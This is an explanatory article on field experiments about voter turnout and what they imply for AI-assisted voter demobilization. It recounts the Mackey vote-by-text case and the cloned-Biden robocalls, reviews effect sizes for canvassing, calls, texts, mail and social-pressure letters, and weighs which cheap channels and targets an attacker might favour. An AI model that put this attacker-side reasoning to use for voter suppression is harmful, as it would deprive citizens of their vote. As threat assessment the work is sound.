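# What turnout field experiments say about the threat of AI-driven voter demobilization

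## What is voter demobilization, and why might AI make it more dangerous than persuasion?

Voter demobilization means causing people who would otherwise have voted to stay home. Mobilization, the aim of get-out-the-vote drives, is the opposite. Persuasion changes which candidate or side a person supports. Much of the public worry about artificial intelligence and elections concerns persuasion through chatbots, fake videos and tailored advertisements. Some researchers argue that AI could do more damage if an attacker used it to keep the other side's supporters at home, because political loyalties are hard to change while many people are only half-committed to voting.

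Getting a voter to switch sides changes the vote margin (the number of votes by which one side leads the other) by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, while keeping a voter at home changes it by only one. Demobilization is therefore more effective than persuasion only if, for the same money and effort, an attacker can keep more than two people at home for every one they could have converted.

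Messages can demobilize people in three ways, which real campaigns mix freely. Procedural deception gives false information about when, where, how or whether a person may vote. Discouragement uses arguments or appeals meant to make voting seem pointless, wrong or not worth the effort. It is hard to outlaw because it need not contain false statements. Intimidation uses fear of what will happen to people who vote.

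Administrative methods can also stop people from voting. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) gives the example of EagleAI, software that lets partisan groups file mass challenges to other people's voter registrations on limited evidence. These challenges go to election officials and don't change the voter's decision about whether to vote, so experiments that send messages to voters cannot measure their effect.

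### Documented attempts

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on social media, used some of them to tell Black Americans and other minorities that neither main candidate deserved their vote. Some of its advertisements called on readers to boycott the election. The US Justice Department's February 2018 indictment of the company described personas that urged minority voters to abstain or to back a third-party candidate. The boycott appeals aimed only to discourage voting, and researchers have since tried to estimate their effect on turnout.

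The "vote from home" scheme of the same year relied on procedural deception. On 1 and 2 November 2016, Douglass Mackey, a pro-Trump Twitter user with about 51,000 followers, posted or reposted three images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. More than four years later, prosecutors charged him with conspiring to injure citizens in the exercise of their right to vote. A jury convicted him in March 2023, and a judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). The statute punishes only agreements between two or more people, and prosecutors had not proved that Mackey saw the private chat in which others planned to spread such images. The court did not decide whether the statute covers lies about how to vote.

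According to the trial record, about 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the number advertised in Mackey's posts. About 98% of them got an automatic reply disowning the advertisement, because the Clinton campaign had noticed similar images and alerted the companies that ran the number. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting. The number of texts is a poor measure of how many people were deceived, since some senders may have been curious or suspicious, and other people were circulating the same number.

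On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a street magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account and reports 9,581 calls to people on a list of likely Democratic primary voters. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state party chair who was running the campaign to write in Biden's name. According to the League of Women Voters, Kramer created and sent the message in 36 hours.

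The call fits more than one category. Telling people that their vote on Tuesday makes no difference is discouragement. The regulator also read the message as falsely claiming that a person could not vote in both the primary and the November election, which is procedural deception. In a civil suit by the League and three voters, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) treated the call as an attempt to intimidate or coerce people into not voting.

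The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because of the gravity of the conduct. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls, settled for $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, 11 of felony voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had told the jurors that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. In November 2025 a federal judge in the civil case ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters and barred him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer said he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC fine, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

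No study appears to have measured whether the calls kept anyone at home. The legal proceedings did not require such a study, because the regulator had to show an intent to defraud or cause harm, and the civil claim rested on an attempt. The available evidence is weak and mixed. All three voters who sued realised that the call was fake and voted, but three people who went on to sue are hardly typical of the nearly ten thousand called. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, but he could have done so even if the calls had lost him some votes. However, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, 2024) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. People who believed the voice may still have ignored its message, and news outlets were already reporting the fake by Monday.

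For the US midterms of November 2026, published material contains more warnings and general counts than cases of this kind. People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The count covers advertisements of every sort, so it doesn't show how many, if any, aimed to lower turnout. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots during the year. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. A month after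 the vote, it is too early to conclude much from the lack of a well-known case. Kramer's calls were discovered overnight partly because confused voters rang back the real person whose number he had used, and a more careful attacker would avoid that.

### The argument in five premises

Young Mie Kim, a journalism professor who studies misinformation networks, put the core of the claim in one line. Persuading people is really hard, she said, but "it's easy to suppress turnout if you target people who are marginalized". The remark comes from an undated press clip, the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Digital vote suppression efforts are targeting marginalized groups, report warns*, and concerns digital campaigns in general. With AI added, the full argument runs as follows:

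1. Persuasion is hard: most voters have settled loyalties, and campaign messages seldom shift them.
2. Turnout is easier to move than vote choice.
3. Whatever raises turnout can be reversed to lower it.
4. AI lowers the cost of doing this to large numbers of people.
5. An attacker can find the right targets, people who would support the other side and who are close to the line between voting and not voting.

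The premises are not equally secure, and the easiest to take for granted is that messages can be reversed. A reminder that the election is on Tuesday can be reversed by giving a false date, but an appeal to civic duty has no obvious opposite that would move people as strongly. Cheaper production helps persuaders as much as suppressors, so it increases both threats without making demobilization the larger one. Kim uses "marginalized" to describe social groups, naming non-white, female and younger voters, whereas a marginal voter is someone whom a small influence could lead to vote or stay home. The two categories only partly overlap, so an attacker who targets a whole social group will direct most of the effort at people who would have voted, or not voted, regardless.

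Poorly targeted messages can also keep the attacker's own supporters from voting. Members of the chat group in the Mackey case worried that Trump supporters would believe the vote-by-text images and stay home, and they discussed how to make clear that the offer was only for Clinton voters.

Simon and Altay (2025) make the general case against alarm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of generative AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024. They argue that predictions of AI-driven chaos did not come true in those years, for reasons that will outlast the particular technology. People resist messages that clash with their interests and values, and tailoring a message to the individual adds little to its effect. AI makes content cheaper to produce, but attention remains scarce, and getting a message in front of a chosen person costs what it did before; they call this the main bottleneck. Liars also had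 inexpensive tools long before AI. A photograph with a false caption often serves them as well as a convincing fake, and the "vote from home" images, for example, needed no AI.

Simon and Altay count lowering turnout among the aims of mass persuasion, so their scepticism formally extends to demobilization. But most of the experiments they cite measured opinions or choice of candidate. Two that measured turnout give the sceptics some support. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at about two million voters had small effects on who voted, and removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect. Neither involved lies about voting procedure. A voter who hears a false polling date can act on it without giving up any belief or loyalty, so resistance to persuasion offers less protection there. Simon and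 Altay also allow that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate, and a last-minute question about a local polling place may be such a case.

The New Hampshire case also does not fit well with their view that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy, because a cloned voice lets a caller exploit the trust that people already place in someone else. AI did not remove the bottleneck of reach, however. The recording cost $150, and *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* estimates that such a fake requires a few dollars and a short snippet of real audio. But Kramer still needed a list of voters, a calling firm and telephone companies willing to carry the calls, and investigators traced him through these.

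### How a turnout field experiment works

Court records can establish what an attacker intended, but to measure a message's effect, researchers need to know how many people would have voted without it. The most reliable way to find out is a turnout field experiment.

Suppose a researcher takes a list of 20,000 registered voters and has a computer pick 10,000 of them at random to receive a recorded call urging them to vote. The other 10,000 get no call. Because of this random assignment, the two groups start out alike in age, party, past voting and everything else, apart from small chance differences. After the election, the researcher looks everyone up in the official records, which in the United States show whether a person voted but not for whom. Turnout measured this way is called validated turnout, and it matters because people often say they voted when they did not. Researchers have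 no such record for persuasion and must ask people whom they chose.

Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 people not assigned a call voted (50%), compared with 5,200 of the 10,000 assigned one (52%). The difference of 2 percentage points (pp) is the intent-to-treat effect, which counts everyone assigned a call, including the many who never picked up. If only 4,000 people listened, and the call had no effect on the other 6,000, then all 200 extra votes came from those 4,000. The effect among people reached is therefore 200 divided by 4,000, or 5 pp. Both numbers are correct, but treating the 5 pp effect on people who heard the message as the effect on everyone on the campaign's list would exaggerate the threat.

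Some of the 2 pp may be luck, since another random draw would have given slightly different groups. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by luck. For two groups, it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share who voted and n is the size of each group. Here it is about 0.7 pp. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.6 to 3.4 pp. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. This one excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many voters.

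An experiment that lowered turnout would work in the same way, except that the effect would be negative. Kramer's 9,581 calls are close to the size of the called group in the example. Even if an equally large group had been randomly left uncalled, and about half of each group normally voted, the margin of error for the difference in turnout would have been plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. A true drop of 1 point, or about 96 votes, would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

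## How much do campaign messages change turnout and votes in field experiments?

Since 1998 political scientists have run turnout experiments on many times more people than Kramer called in New Hampshire, covering all the usual forms of campaign contact. Nearly all of these experiments tested ways to raise turnout, so they directly measure mobilization. They are still a useful guide to how many people an attacker could reach at the door, by phone or on a screen, and how much the messages could affect them.

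The broadest set of figures comes from Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*. They re-analysed 240 American experiments that Donald Green and Alan Gerber had collected for a 2019 book, and sorted them by electoral salience, meaning public interest in the election. General elections in even-numbered years, when voters choose the House of Representatives, count as high-salience. Primaries, local contests and special elections count as low-salience. For the six mobilization methods with at least four experiments in each group, the average effect on turnout was 33% to 62% smaller in high-salience elections.

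They give two explanations. People who stay home even in a presidential year tend to care less about politics, so they are harder to mobilize. And when several campaigns are already knocking on the same doors, the control group hears from them too, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more contact. These other contacts would also weaken the effect of a suppression message. But the first explanation doesn't apply to suppression, because an attacker targets people who plan to vote, and a big election has more of them.

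The collection has gaps that could bias the averages in either direction. Academics struggle to publish null results, while campaigns have reason to hide both their failures and their best methods. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential election years.

Older, smaller studies suggested that turnout was far easier to change. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2017) describes one from 1984 in which researchers phoned some of a group of 60 Ohio State students and asked them to predict whether they would vote the next day. Turnout was 23 pp higher among the students they phoned than among the rest. A replication in 2000, about ten times larger, found an effect of −0.1 pp, and two later ones found about 2 pp. Early results for any new technique deserve suspicion when they come from a few dozen people.

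### Visits and live phone calls

The modern experiments began in New Haven, Connecticut, before the 1998 election. Gerber and Green randomly assigned some of about 31,000 registered voters to receive a visit from a canvasser, a call from a commercial phone bank, or one to three pieces of mail. All the messages were nonpartisan. The visits raised turnout by about 8 percentage points among the people the canvassers spoke to, and each piece of mail raised it by about half a point. The phone calls had no measurable effect.

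Other researchers then checked whether the canvassing result held elsewhere. In six cities in 2001, visits raised turnout by 7.1 percentage points among people contacted, with a standard error of 2.2. People who answer the door may differ from people who don't, so a 2002 study in Denver and Minneapolis compared only people who answered. Canvassers asked half of them to vote and the other half to recycle. Turnout was 56.3% in the voting group and 47.7% in the recycling group. It also rose among the housemates of people who heard the voting message.

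Across all the canvassing experiments, Mann and Haenschen estimate that canvassing raised turnout among the people reached by 4.58 pp in low-salience elections and 3.05 pp in high-salience ones. But canvassers usually reach only 25% to 30% of the people on their lists. Multiplying the high-salience effect by those contact rates gives an intent-to-treat effect of 0.8 to 0.9 pp, so a campaign that set out to visit 1,000 people would gain eight or nine votes.

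Live phone calls lose even more of their effect in this way. In 1998, Gerber and Green tested calls from a commercial phone bank on 17,100 voters in West Haven, next to New Haven. In *Do Phone Calls Increase Voter Turnout in the United States?*, J-PAL (a research centre that runs and summarises randomized evaluations) explains that some people got a call about voting, some got a call about donating blood, and the rest got no call. The three groups voted at about the same rate. People who answered the voting call voted more than people who could not be reached, but the same gap appeared with the blood-donation calls. A campaign that compared only the people it reached with those it didn't would have mistaken an existing difference for an effect of its calls.

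A much larger test followed in Iowa and Michigan in 2002, with 60,000 people on the calling list and more than a million in the control group. The calls produced roughly one extra vote for every 280 people the callers spoke to. Estimates from other large studies of commercial calls have ranged from one extra vote per 55 conversations to one per 500.

Part of that spread seems to come from how the callers talk. Gerber and Green report that commercial callers complete 50 or more calls an hour, and their employers are paying for volume. When the political scientist David Nickerson had a phone bank deliver a chatty, unhurried script to young people, calls in the final week before the election produced one vote for every 20 contacts, but calls in the three weeks before that had no apparent effect. In 2010, four phone banks each called more than 100,000 voters with an identical script. The two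 firms that specialised in political or fundraising calls raised turnout among people they spoke to by 0.9 and 1.4 pp, while the two general-purpose firms raised it by only 0.2 pp.

Volunteer calls raise turnout more than paid calls on average. Mann and Haenschen estimate that in high-salience elections, volunteer calls raise turnout by 2.28 pp among people reached, and paid calls by 0.74 pp. They assume that about one call in ten gets through, so the effects among everyone assigned a call are 0.23 and 0.07 pp, or about two extra votes per 1,000 people for volunteer calls and less than one for paid calls.

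The gap between attentive and hurried calls matters because conversational AI might make attentive calls for little more than the price of a recording. All the live callers in these experiments were human, so we can't tell from the results whether AI calls would work like a volunteer's or like a robocall. The results do show that a better conversation helps only with the minority of people who pick up.

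### Texts from friends and texts from strangers

Schein, Vafa and colleagues, in *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*, studied the 2018 midterm elections and found an effect as large as New Haven's without any face-to-face contact. They analysed data from Outvote, a phone app that helped people remind their friends to vote. Users picked a queue of contacts and sent each one either a stock reminder or a message of their own. In queues of five or more, the app skipped each contact with 5% probability, and the skipped contacts formed the control group.

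Many contacts did not get the treatment the app assigned them. Users often gave up before the end of a long queue, so only 29% of the contacts who were not skipped got a message. Some users noticed a missing friend and went back, so 13% of the skipped contacts got one anyway. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference in turnout between the two groups by the difference in the share who received a text. This gives the effect of a text on people whose friend would text them unless the app skipped them. To reduce errors in matching phone contacts to voting records, the researchers kept only the 30% of people whom two databases matched to the same voter. They also limited the sample to people near the front of a queue.

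The estimated effect is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3. The true effect could be as small as that of a decent phone call or larger than any other in this literature. The estimate is also for messages that users sent to friends they had chosen to contact. An attacker can copy a friendly reminder word for word, but the recipient still has to believe that it comes from a friend. An attacker might gain some of that trust through impersonation, as Kramer tried to do with Biden's voice.

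Text messages from strangers do far less. These "cold texts", which campaigns send to numbers from voter lists, raised turnout by 0.58 pp in low-salience elections and 0.22 pp in high-salience ones. Adding experiments from other countries hardly changed the high-salience figure but doubled the low-salience one to 1.18 pp, according to Mann and Haenschen's *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience* (2024).

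Texts to people who had agreed to hear from the sender might be expected to do better, and the average for high-salience elections is indeed 0.68 pp. But the interval in the supplement runs from −0.05 to 1.41 and so includes zero. (The article prints the lower end as 0.05, apparently because the minus sign went missing.)

### Recorded calls

Robocalls are the closest match in form to the New Hampshire case. The day before the Texas Republican primary of March 2006, a state supreme court candidate's campaign sent a recorded endorsement by Governor Rick Perry to households that strongly supported Perry and were likely to vote. For them, he was about as credible a source as a campaign could hope for. The main experiment assigned the call to all eligible households in half of 1,597 precincts, which let the researchers compare turnout and each candidate's official vote count. According to J-PAL's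 *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, the recording reached 85% of its targets, mostly on answering machines. Neither turnout nor the candidate's margin changed by a statistically significant amount, though both estimates were in his favour.

The best evidence that robocalls can work comes from *The Efficacy of Political Advertising* (Kling and Stratmann 2016). A political consulting firm identified likely Republicans in six states who had voted in exactly two of the previous four primary and general elections, reasoning that they were marginal voters. The researchers then randomly assigned these voters' landlines to receive no calls, or recorded calls on one, three or six days before the November 2014 election. Because they could not tell who in a household had picked up, they counted every registered voter there, 539,567 people in all.

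Turnout in the control group was 48.9%, and the calls raised it by an average of 0.32 percentage points, an effect that was only marginally significant, at the 10% level. The evidence was much stronger for calls on three days, which raised turnout by 0.65 points. The effects of calls on one day or on six were too small to distinguish from zero.

Kling and Stratmann's statement that robocalls can add a full percentage point to turnout applies only to households that answered a later call. Eight months after the election, they placed another recorded call to everyone, including the control group, and compared only the households that answered. Among those people, who were presumably more likely to have heard the original messages, calls on three days raised turnout by 1.03 percentage points. Some of their other estimates are harder to believe, including one of 4.43 points that controls for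 voting precinct. In a randomized experiment, such controls should make an estimate more precise without changing it much, so the comparisons without them deserve more weight.

The journal version, Kling and Stratmann (2022), *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (GOTV means "get out the vote"), describes the same experiment, so it should not count as a second success. It reports three additional votes for every thousand people called.

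Mann and Haenschen report that robocalls raise turnout by an average of 0.58 pp in low-salience elections and exactly zero in high-salience ones. The zero comes from only two experiments, and they seem to have put Kling and Stratmann's experiment in the low-salience group even though it took place in a midterm general election. Moving it to the high-salience group and weighting the three experiments by their precision gives an average of about 0.1 pp, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.4. On this evidence, an ordinary robocall before a national election adds between zero and four voters per thousand people.

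### Email, advertisements and Facebook

Email is even cheaper and has even less effect. Gerber and Green report that emails urging people to vote had negligible effects in 13 experiments covering almost a quarter of a million people. The one exception was an email from the official registrar of voters, which raised turnout slightly, while an identical email from a nonpartisan group had no effect. The sender's apparent authority made the difference, and a forger could imitate that authority to deceive voters.

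Rock the Vote, a group that registers young people, tested Facebook advertisements on people it already had contact with. In 2012 the researchers assigned about 365,000 people to see the advertisements and about as many to a control group. Turnout was 56.5% in both groups. The next year, with about 46,500 people in each group, turnout was 14.0% in the assigned group and 14.6% in the control group. Facebook delivered the advertisements to only 41% of the assigned group in the first year and 54% in the second.

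Facebook itself had more success in the 2010 midterm election, in an experiment on about 61 million of its users. One group saw a banner saying it was election day, with a link to find a polling place and a button to report having voted. Another saw the same banner with the faces of up to six friends who had pressed the button. A control group saw neither. The researchers could check official turnout for about one user in ten. The plain banner had no effect, and the version with friends raised turnout by 0.39 pp.

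Gerber and Green point out that outsiders cannot pay to put such a banner in people's feeds. Outsiders can buy advertisements, as Rock the Vote did. A platform's owner is therefore much better placed to influence turnout than a campaign or a foreign government using the platform.

### Letters that expose non-voters

The largest reliable effect of any written message comes from a letter that makes failing to vote embarrassing. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) tested four letters before Michigan's August 2006 primary, in which few races were competitive. They randomly assigned 80,003 households to receive one of the letters eleven days before the vote and another 99,999 to a control group (J-PAL, *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*).

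All four letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote. The mildest contained only that message and raised turnout by 1.8 pp over the control group's 29.7%. A second added that researchers were studying who voted, and it raised turnout by 2.5 pp. The "self" letter listed whether each member of the household had voted in recent elections and promised an updated list after the upcoming election. It raised turnout by 4.9 pp. The "neighbors" letter also listed the voting records of people living nearby, so recipients knew that their neighbors would see theirs. Turnout in that group was 37.8%, an increase of 8.1 pp.

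These are intent-to-treat effects, which makes them even more striking beside the canvassing results. J-PAL estimates that an additional vote cost $1.93 with the "neighbors" letter, compared with about $20 for canvassing and more than $35 for phone banks.

Gerber and Green relate results of this kind to a standard model of the decision to vote. A person votes if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the person gains if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the cost of voting in time and trouble. In an election with millions of voters p is close to zero, so pB is too, and the decision comes down to D against C. That fits the experiments fairly well. In New Haven, telling people that the race was close worked no better than other appeals, and simple reminders, which might be expected to lower C a little, have hardly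 any effect. Threatening to show the neighbours who stayed home gives D a hard push.

In this model, giving people a false polling place or warning them of long queues affects C, and telling them that voting is pointless affects p, B or D. Experiments that lowered turnout can help show whether people respond as readily to messages that discourage voting as to messages that encourage it.

Conditions in Michigan were favourable, however, because the researchers had selected people with a moderate chance of voting and little else was happening in the election. *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) tested a close copy of the "neighbors" letter in Wisconsin in June 2012, when voters were deciding whether to remove Governor Scott Walker. The candidates and their supporters spent about $32 for every vote cast. A progressive group mailed the letters to most of a list of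 664,020 likely Democratic voters, leaving 5% as the control group. Turnout in the control group was 65.4%, and the letters raised turnout by 1.0 percentage points.

Part of the drop from 8.1 came from the mailing list. Two in five of the people on it had more than a 90% chance of voting anyway, leaving little to gain. But even among people with a 40% to 60% chance of voting the effect was only 3.6 pp, less than half of Michigan's. The wording also differed in places. At 55 cents a letter, each additional vote cost $52. (Mann and Haenschen's rule counts this recall as a low-salience election because it was not held in November, so their low-salience average for such mail includes it.)

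The backlash in Wisconsin also showed why campaigns hesitate to use the method. Within days the local and national press were covering the letters, and the group received 2,162 angry or anxious messages, enough to overwhelm its staff. A covert attacker would have to weigh the risk of publicity, since people show journalists letters that are unpleasant enough to change behaviour.

A gentler letter avoids most of the outrage. Before the 2014 midterm election, the Voter Participation Center, a nonpartisan group, mailed people a "report card" that compared their own voting with what was typical in their state. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) analysed the mailing in *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts*, using data on 1.97 million people in 17 states, more than all earlier experiments of this type combined. The mailing raised turnout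 by 0.7 pp, with little variation between states. This is probably the most dependable single estimate of the effect of social pressure on turnout in a national election, and it is less than a tenth of the Michigan result.

Mail without social pressure has an even smaller effect. Mann and Haenschen estimate that it raises turnout by an average of 0.28 pp in high-salience elections. In presidential years alone, the estimate is 0.05 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mail that argues for a candidate or a cause has no detectable effect on turnout. Gerber and Green find an average effect of 0.01 pp across 19 studies, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12.

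### Do campaign messages change how people vote?

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They combined 40 earlier field experiments and found an average effect of zero. They then ran nine of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold and also had an average effect of zero.

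Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero, but with two exceptions, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science teaching site. Persuasion can work when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invests heavily in finding voters who might be persuaded. It can also work when a campaign contacts people long before election day and measures the effect straight away, but this effect tends to fade before anyone votes.

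The exception for careful targeting is the more important one for a threat assessment. In a policy brief, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran small experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters responded to its message, and then concentrated on similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition would have. The figure measures the gain over poorly targeted canvassing, which may have achieved nothing. It also depends on canvassers getting people to talk to them. Even so, it shows that a campaign able to test its messages quickly can find persuadable voters whom an average effect conceals.

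Advertising also has small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context...*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments, in which participants watched an advertisement and then answered questions. The average effects on opinions of the candidates and on voting intentions were small, and they did not vary greatly with who had paid for the advertisement, who was watching or when. The advertisements would probably have smaller effects outside a survey, where people can look away.

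These field experiments don't settle what a long exchange with a chatbot can do, because they tested scripts, leaflets and brief doorstep conversations. Experiments on AI persuasion need separate treatment. The field experiments also concern general elections, where most people already vote by party label. Voters in a primary or referendum have less information to guide their choice.

### Turnout and vote choice compared

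The table gives effects in percentage points. For visits and live calls, it shows both the effect among people reached and the effect on everyone assigned, assuming that canvassers reach 25% of their list and callers 10%.

| Method | Counted among | Low-salience elections | High-salience elections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Turnout** | | | | |
| Door-to-door visits | People reached | 4.58 | 3.05 | Mann and Haenschen |
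| | Everyone assigned | 1.15 | 0.76 | |
| Volunteer phone calls | People reached | 3.62 | 2.28 | Mann and Haenschen |
| | Everyone assigned | 0.36 | 0.23 | |
| Paid phone calls | People reached | 1.66 | 0.74 | Mann and Haenschen |
| | Everyone assigned | 0.17 | 0.07 | |
| Texts from friends | People reached | – | 8.3 (interval 1.2 to 15.3) | Schein and colleagues |
| "Neighbors" letter | Everyone assigned | 8.1 (Michigan primary) | 1.0 (Wisconsin recall) | Rogers and colleagues |
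| All social-pressure mail | Everyone assigned | 2.45 | 1.38 | Mann and Haenschen |
| Other mail | Everyone assigned | 0.46 | 0.28 | Mann and Haenschen |
| Texts from strangers | Everyone assigned | 0.58 | 0.22 | Mann and Haenschen |
| Robocalls | Everyone assigned | 0.58 | 0.00 (about 0.1 after moving one experiment) | Mann and Haenschen |
| Facebook banner showing friends | Everyone assigned | – | 0.39 | Gerber and Green |
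| Facebook banner without friends | Everyone assigned | – | 0.00 | Gerber and Green |
| Facebook advertisements | Everyone assigned | −0.6 | 0.0 | Gerber and Green |
| **Vote choice** | | | | |
| Campaign contact and advertising | Average of 49 experiments | – | About 0 | Kalla and Broockman |

Turnout moves more than vote choice in these experiments, which supports the second premise of the argument for worrying about demobilization. But the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. Converting a voter changes the vote margin by two votes, while keeping one home changes it by one, so a persuasive message needs only half the effect to change the margin as much. Texts from strangers raise turnout by 0.22 pp in a high-salience election, and a message that converted 0.11% of its targets would match that. Few persuasion experiments could distinguish an effect of 0.11 pp from zero, because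 they rely on surveys, which are expensive and lose many participants. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that cheap mass messages change turnout more easily than vote choice.

The channels an attacker could scale up most cheaply are also the weakest. Emails, online advertisements, robocalls and texts from strangers all have effects below 1 percentage point, and several have no detectable effect. AI can write any number of these messages, but the experiments give little reason to think that wording limited their effects. Their low cost partly makes up for their weakness. Kling and Stratmann estimate that their robocalls cost about $9 per additional vote, compared with $52 for the Wisconsin letters, even though each call had a smaller effect than each letter. An attacker with a small budget and a long list of phone numbers might reasonably prefer robocalls.

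The largest effects depend on social accountability, the sense that other people will know whether one voted. The Michigan letters and the Facebook banner with friends' faces work through it, and friends' texts may too. It also helps robocalls. In Michigan's 2008 primary, a recorded message reminding people that voting records are public raised turnout by about 2 pp among those reached. All of these methods work because most people approve of voting. Someone trying to keep voters at home would be working against that norm, and could not reverse the Michigan letter's effect by threatening to reveal who had voted, except in a community where voting is itself frowned upon or dangerous. Without social pressure, the effects an attacker could try to reverse are mostly those in the lower half of the turnout figures, which range from zero to about a quarter of a point in national elections.

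## Have randomized experiments ever lowered turnout?

A few randomized experiments have lowered turnout, mostly by accident. Researchers or the groups they worked with set out to raise turnout, inform voters or build trust in elections, and official records later showed that fewer people had voted. The one experiment that deliberately lied to voters about when an election would happen used a mock election on a university campus.

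Law and research ethics explain most of the gap. In *Keeping Out the Vote*, Barton (2012) describes first trying to run that experiment in student government elections at a public university of about 30,000 students. Administrators called the idea sound but would not let a researcher "tamper" with the elections. Barton then asked about private votes, such as those of homeowners' associations, and concluded that deceiving their members could lead to a lawsuit. In public elections, some American states make it a crime to trick people out of voting. In *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, a study of fraudulent calls in Canada, Cornwall and Kessler (2012) also attribute the lack of field experiments to legal and ethical concerns. Estimates of demobilization therefore usually start from the effects measured in mobilization experiments, with the sign reversed.

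### Do the mobilization results work in reverse?

In the model where a person votes if pB + D > C, the person's net inclination to vote is u = pB + D − C, and they vote when u is above zero. A message that raises everyone's u by a small amount δ brings in the people whose u was between −δ and zero, while a message that lowers it by δ loses those whose u was between zero and δ. If these two groups are about the same size, the two messages should have about equal and opposite effects on turnout, even in an election where most people vote.

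Discouraging people from voting probably has a smaller effect than encouraging them by the same means. Most people already think they ought to vote, so a mobilizer adds a reason or a reminder, while a demobilizer has to overcome both habit and a sense of duty. In a contested race, the same voter also hears parties, friends and news outlets urging them to vote. Someone persuaded on Sunday not to vote can reconsider until the polls close on Tuesday, and people who have already voted early can't be discouraged.

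Procedural deception may lower turnout more than accurate information raises it. Barton divides the cost of voting, C, into material costs such as travel and queues, psychic costs such as social pressure, and the cognitive cost of remembering when and where to vote. True information can lower the cognitive cost only slightly, because most people who intend to vote already know the details and the cost for them is close to zero. In earlier experiments that Barton reviews, adding the polling place to a get-out-the-vote message, or a helpline number to a text, did not raise turnout significantly more than a plain reminder. A false polling place could still lower turnout despite these results, because a lie that people believe can raise the cognitive cost until they miss the election, even if they were committed to voting.

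### False information about the election

Barton ran the mock election alongside Virginia's 2009 election for governor. Students registered by the same deadline as real voters and chose among the same candidates, but voted online. Everyone who voted entered a draw for $1,000, which stood in for the satisfaction of voting in a real election. Barton divided the 380 students who registered into four equal groups. One group received an email on election morning falsely announcing that the election was off. Another received a warning about such messages a week earlier. A third received both, and the control group received neither.

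Turnout was 11.6% in the control group and 6.3% among students who got only the false email. Barton writes in the abstract that the misinformation cut turnout by half, and Cornwall and Kessler repeat the figure. But each group had 95 students, so 11 people voted in the control group and 6 in the false-email group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of 13.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.8, and Barton acknowledges that the result is not significant at conventional levels. An experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%.

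Among students not taking a politics-related degree, the estimated drop was 8 to 10 percentage points. Barton suggests that people who follow politics less are easier to mislead. This is plausible, but the estimate comes from even fewer students.

The setting could have made the effect larger or smaller than in a real election. The students had little reason beyond the prize to vote, and they had no party workers or neighbours to tell them the email was false. But the email came from an unfamiliar private address, while earlier messages about the mock election had come from an official-looking one. An attacker who could imitate the official address might fool more people.

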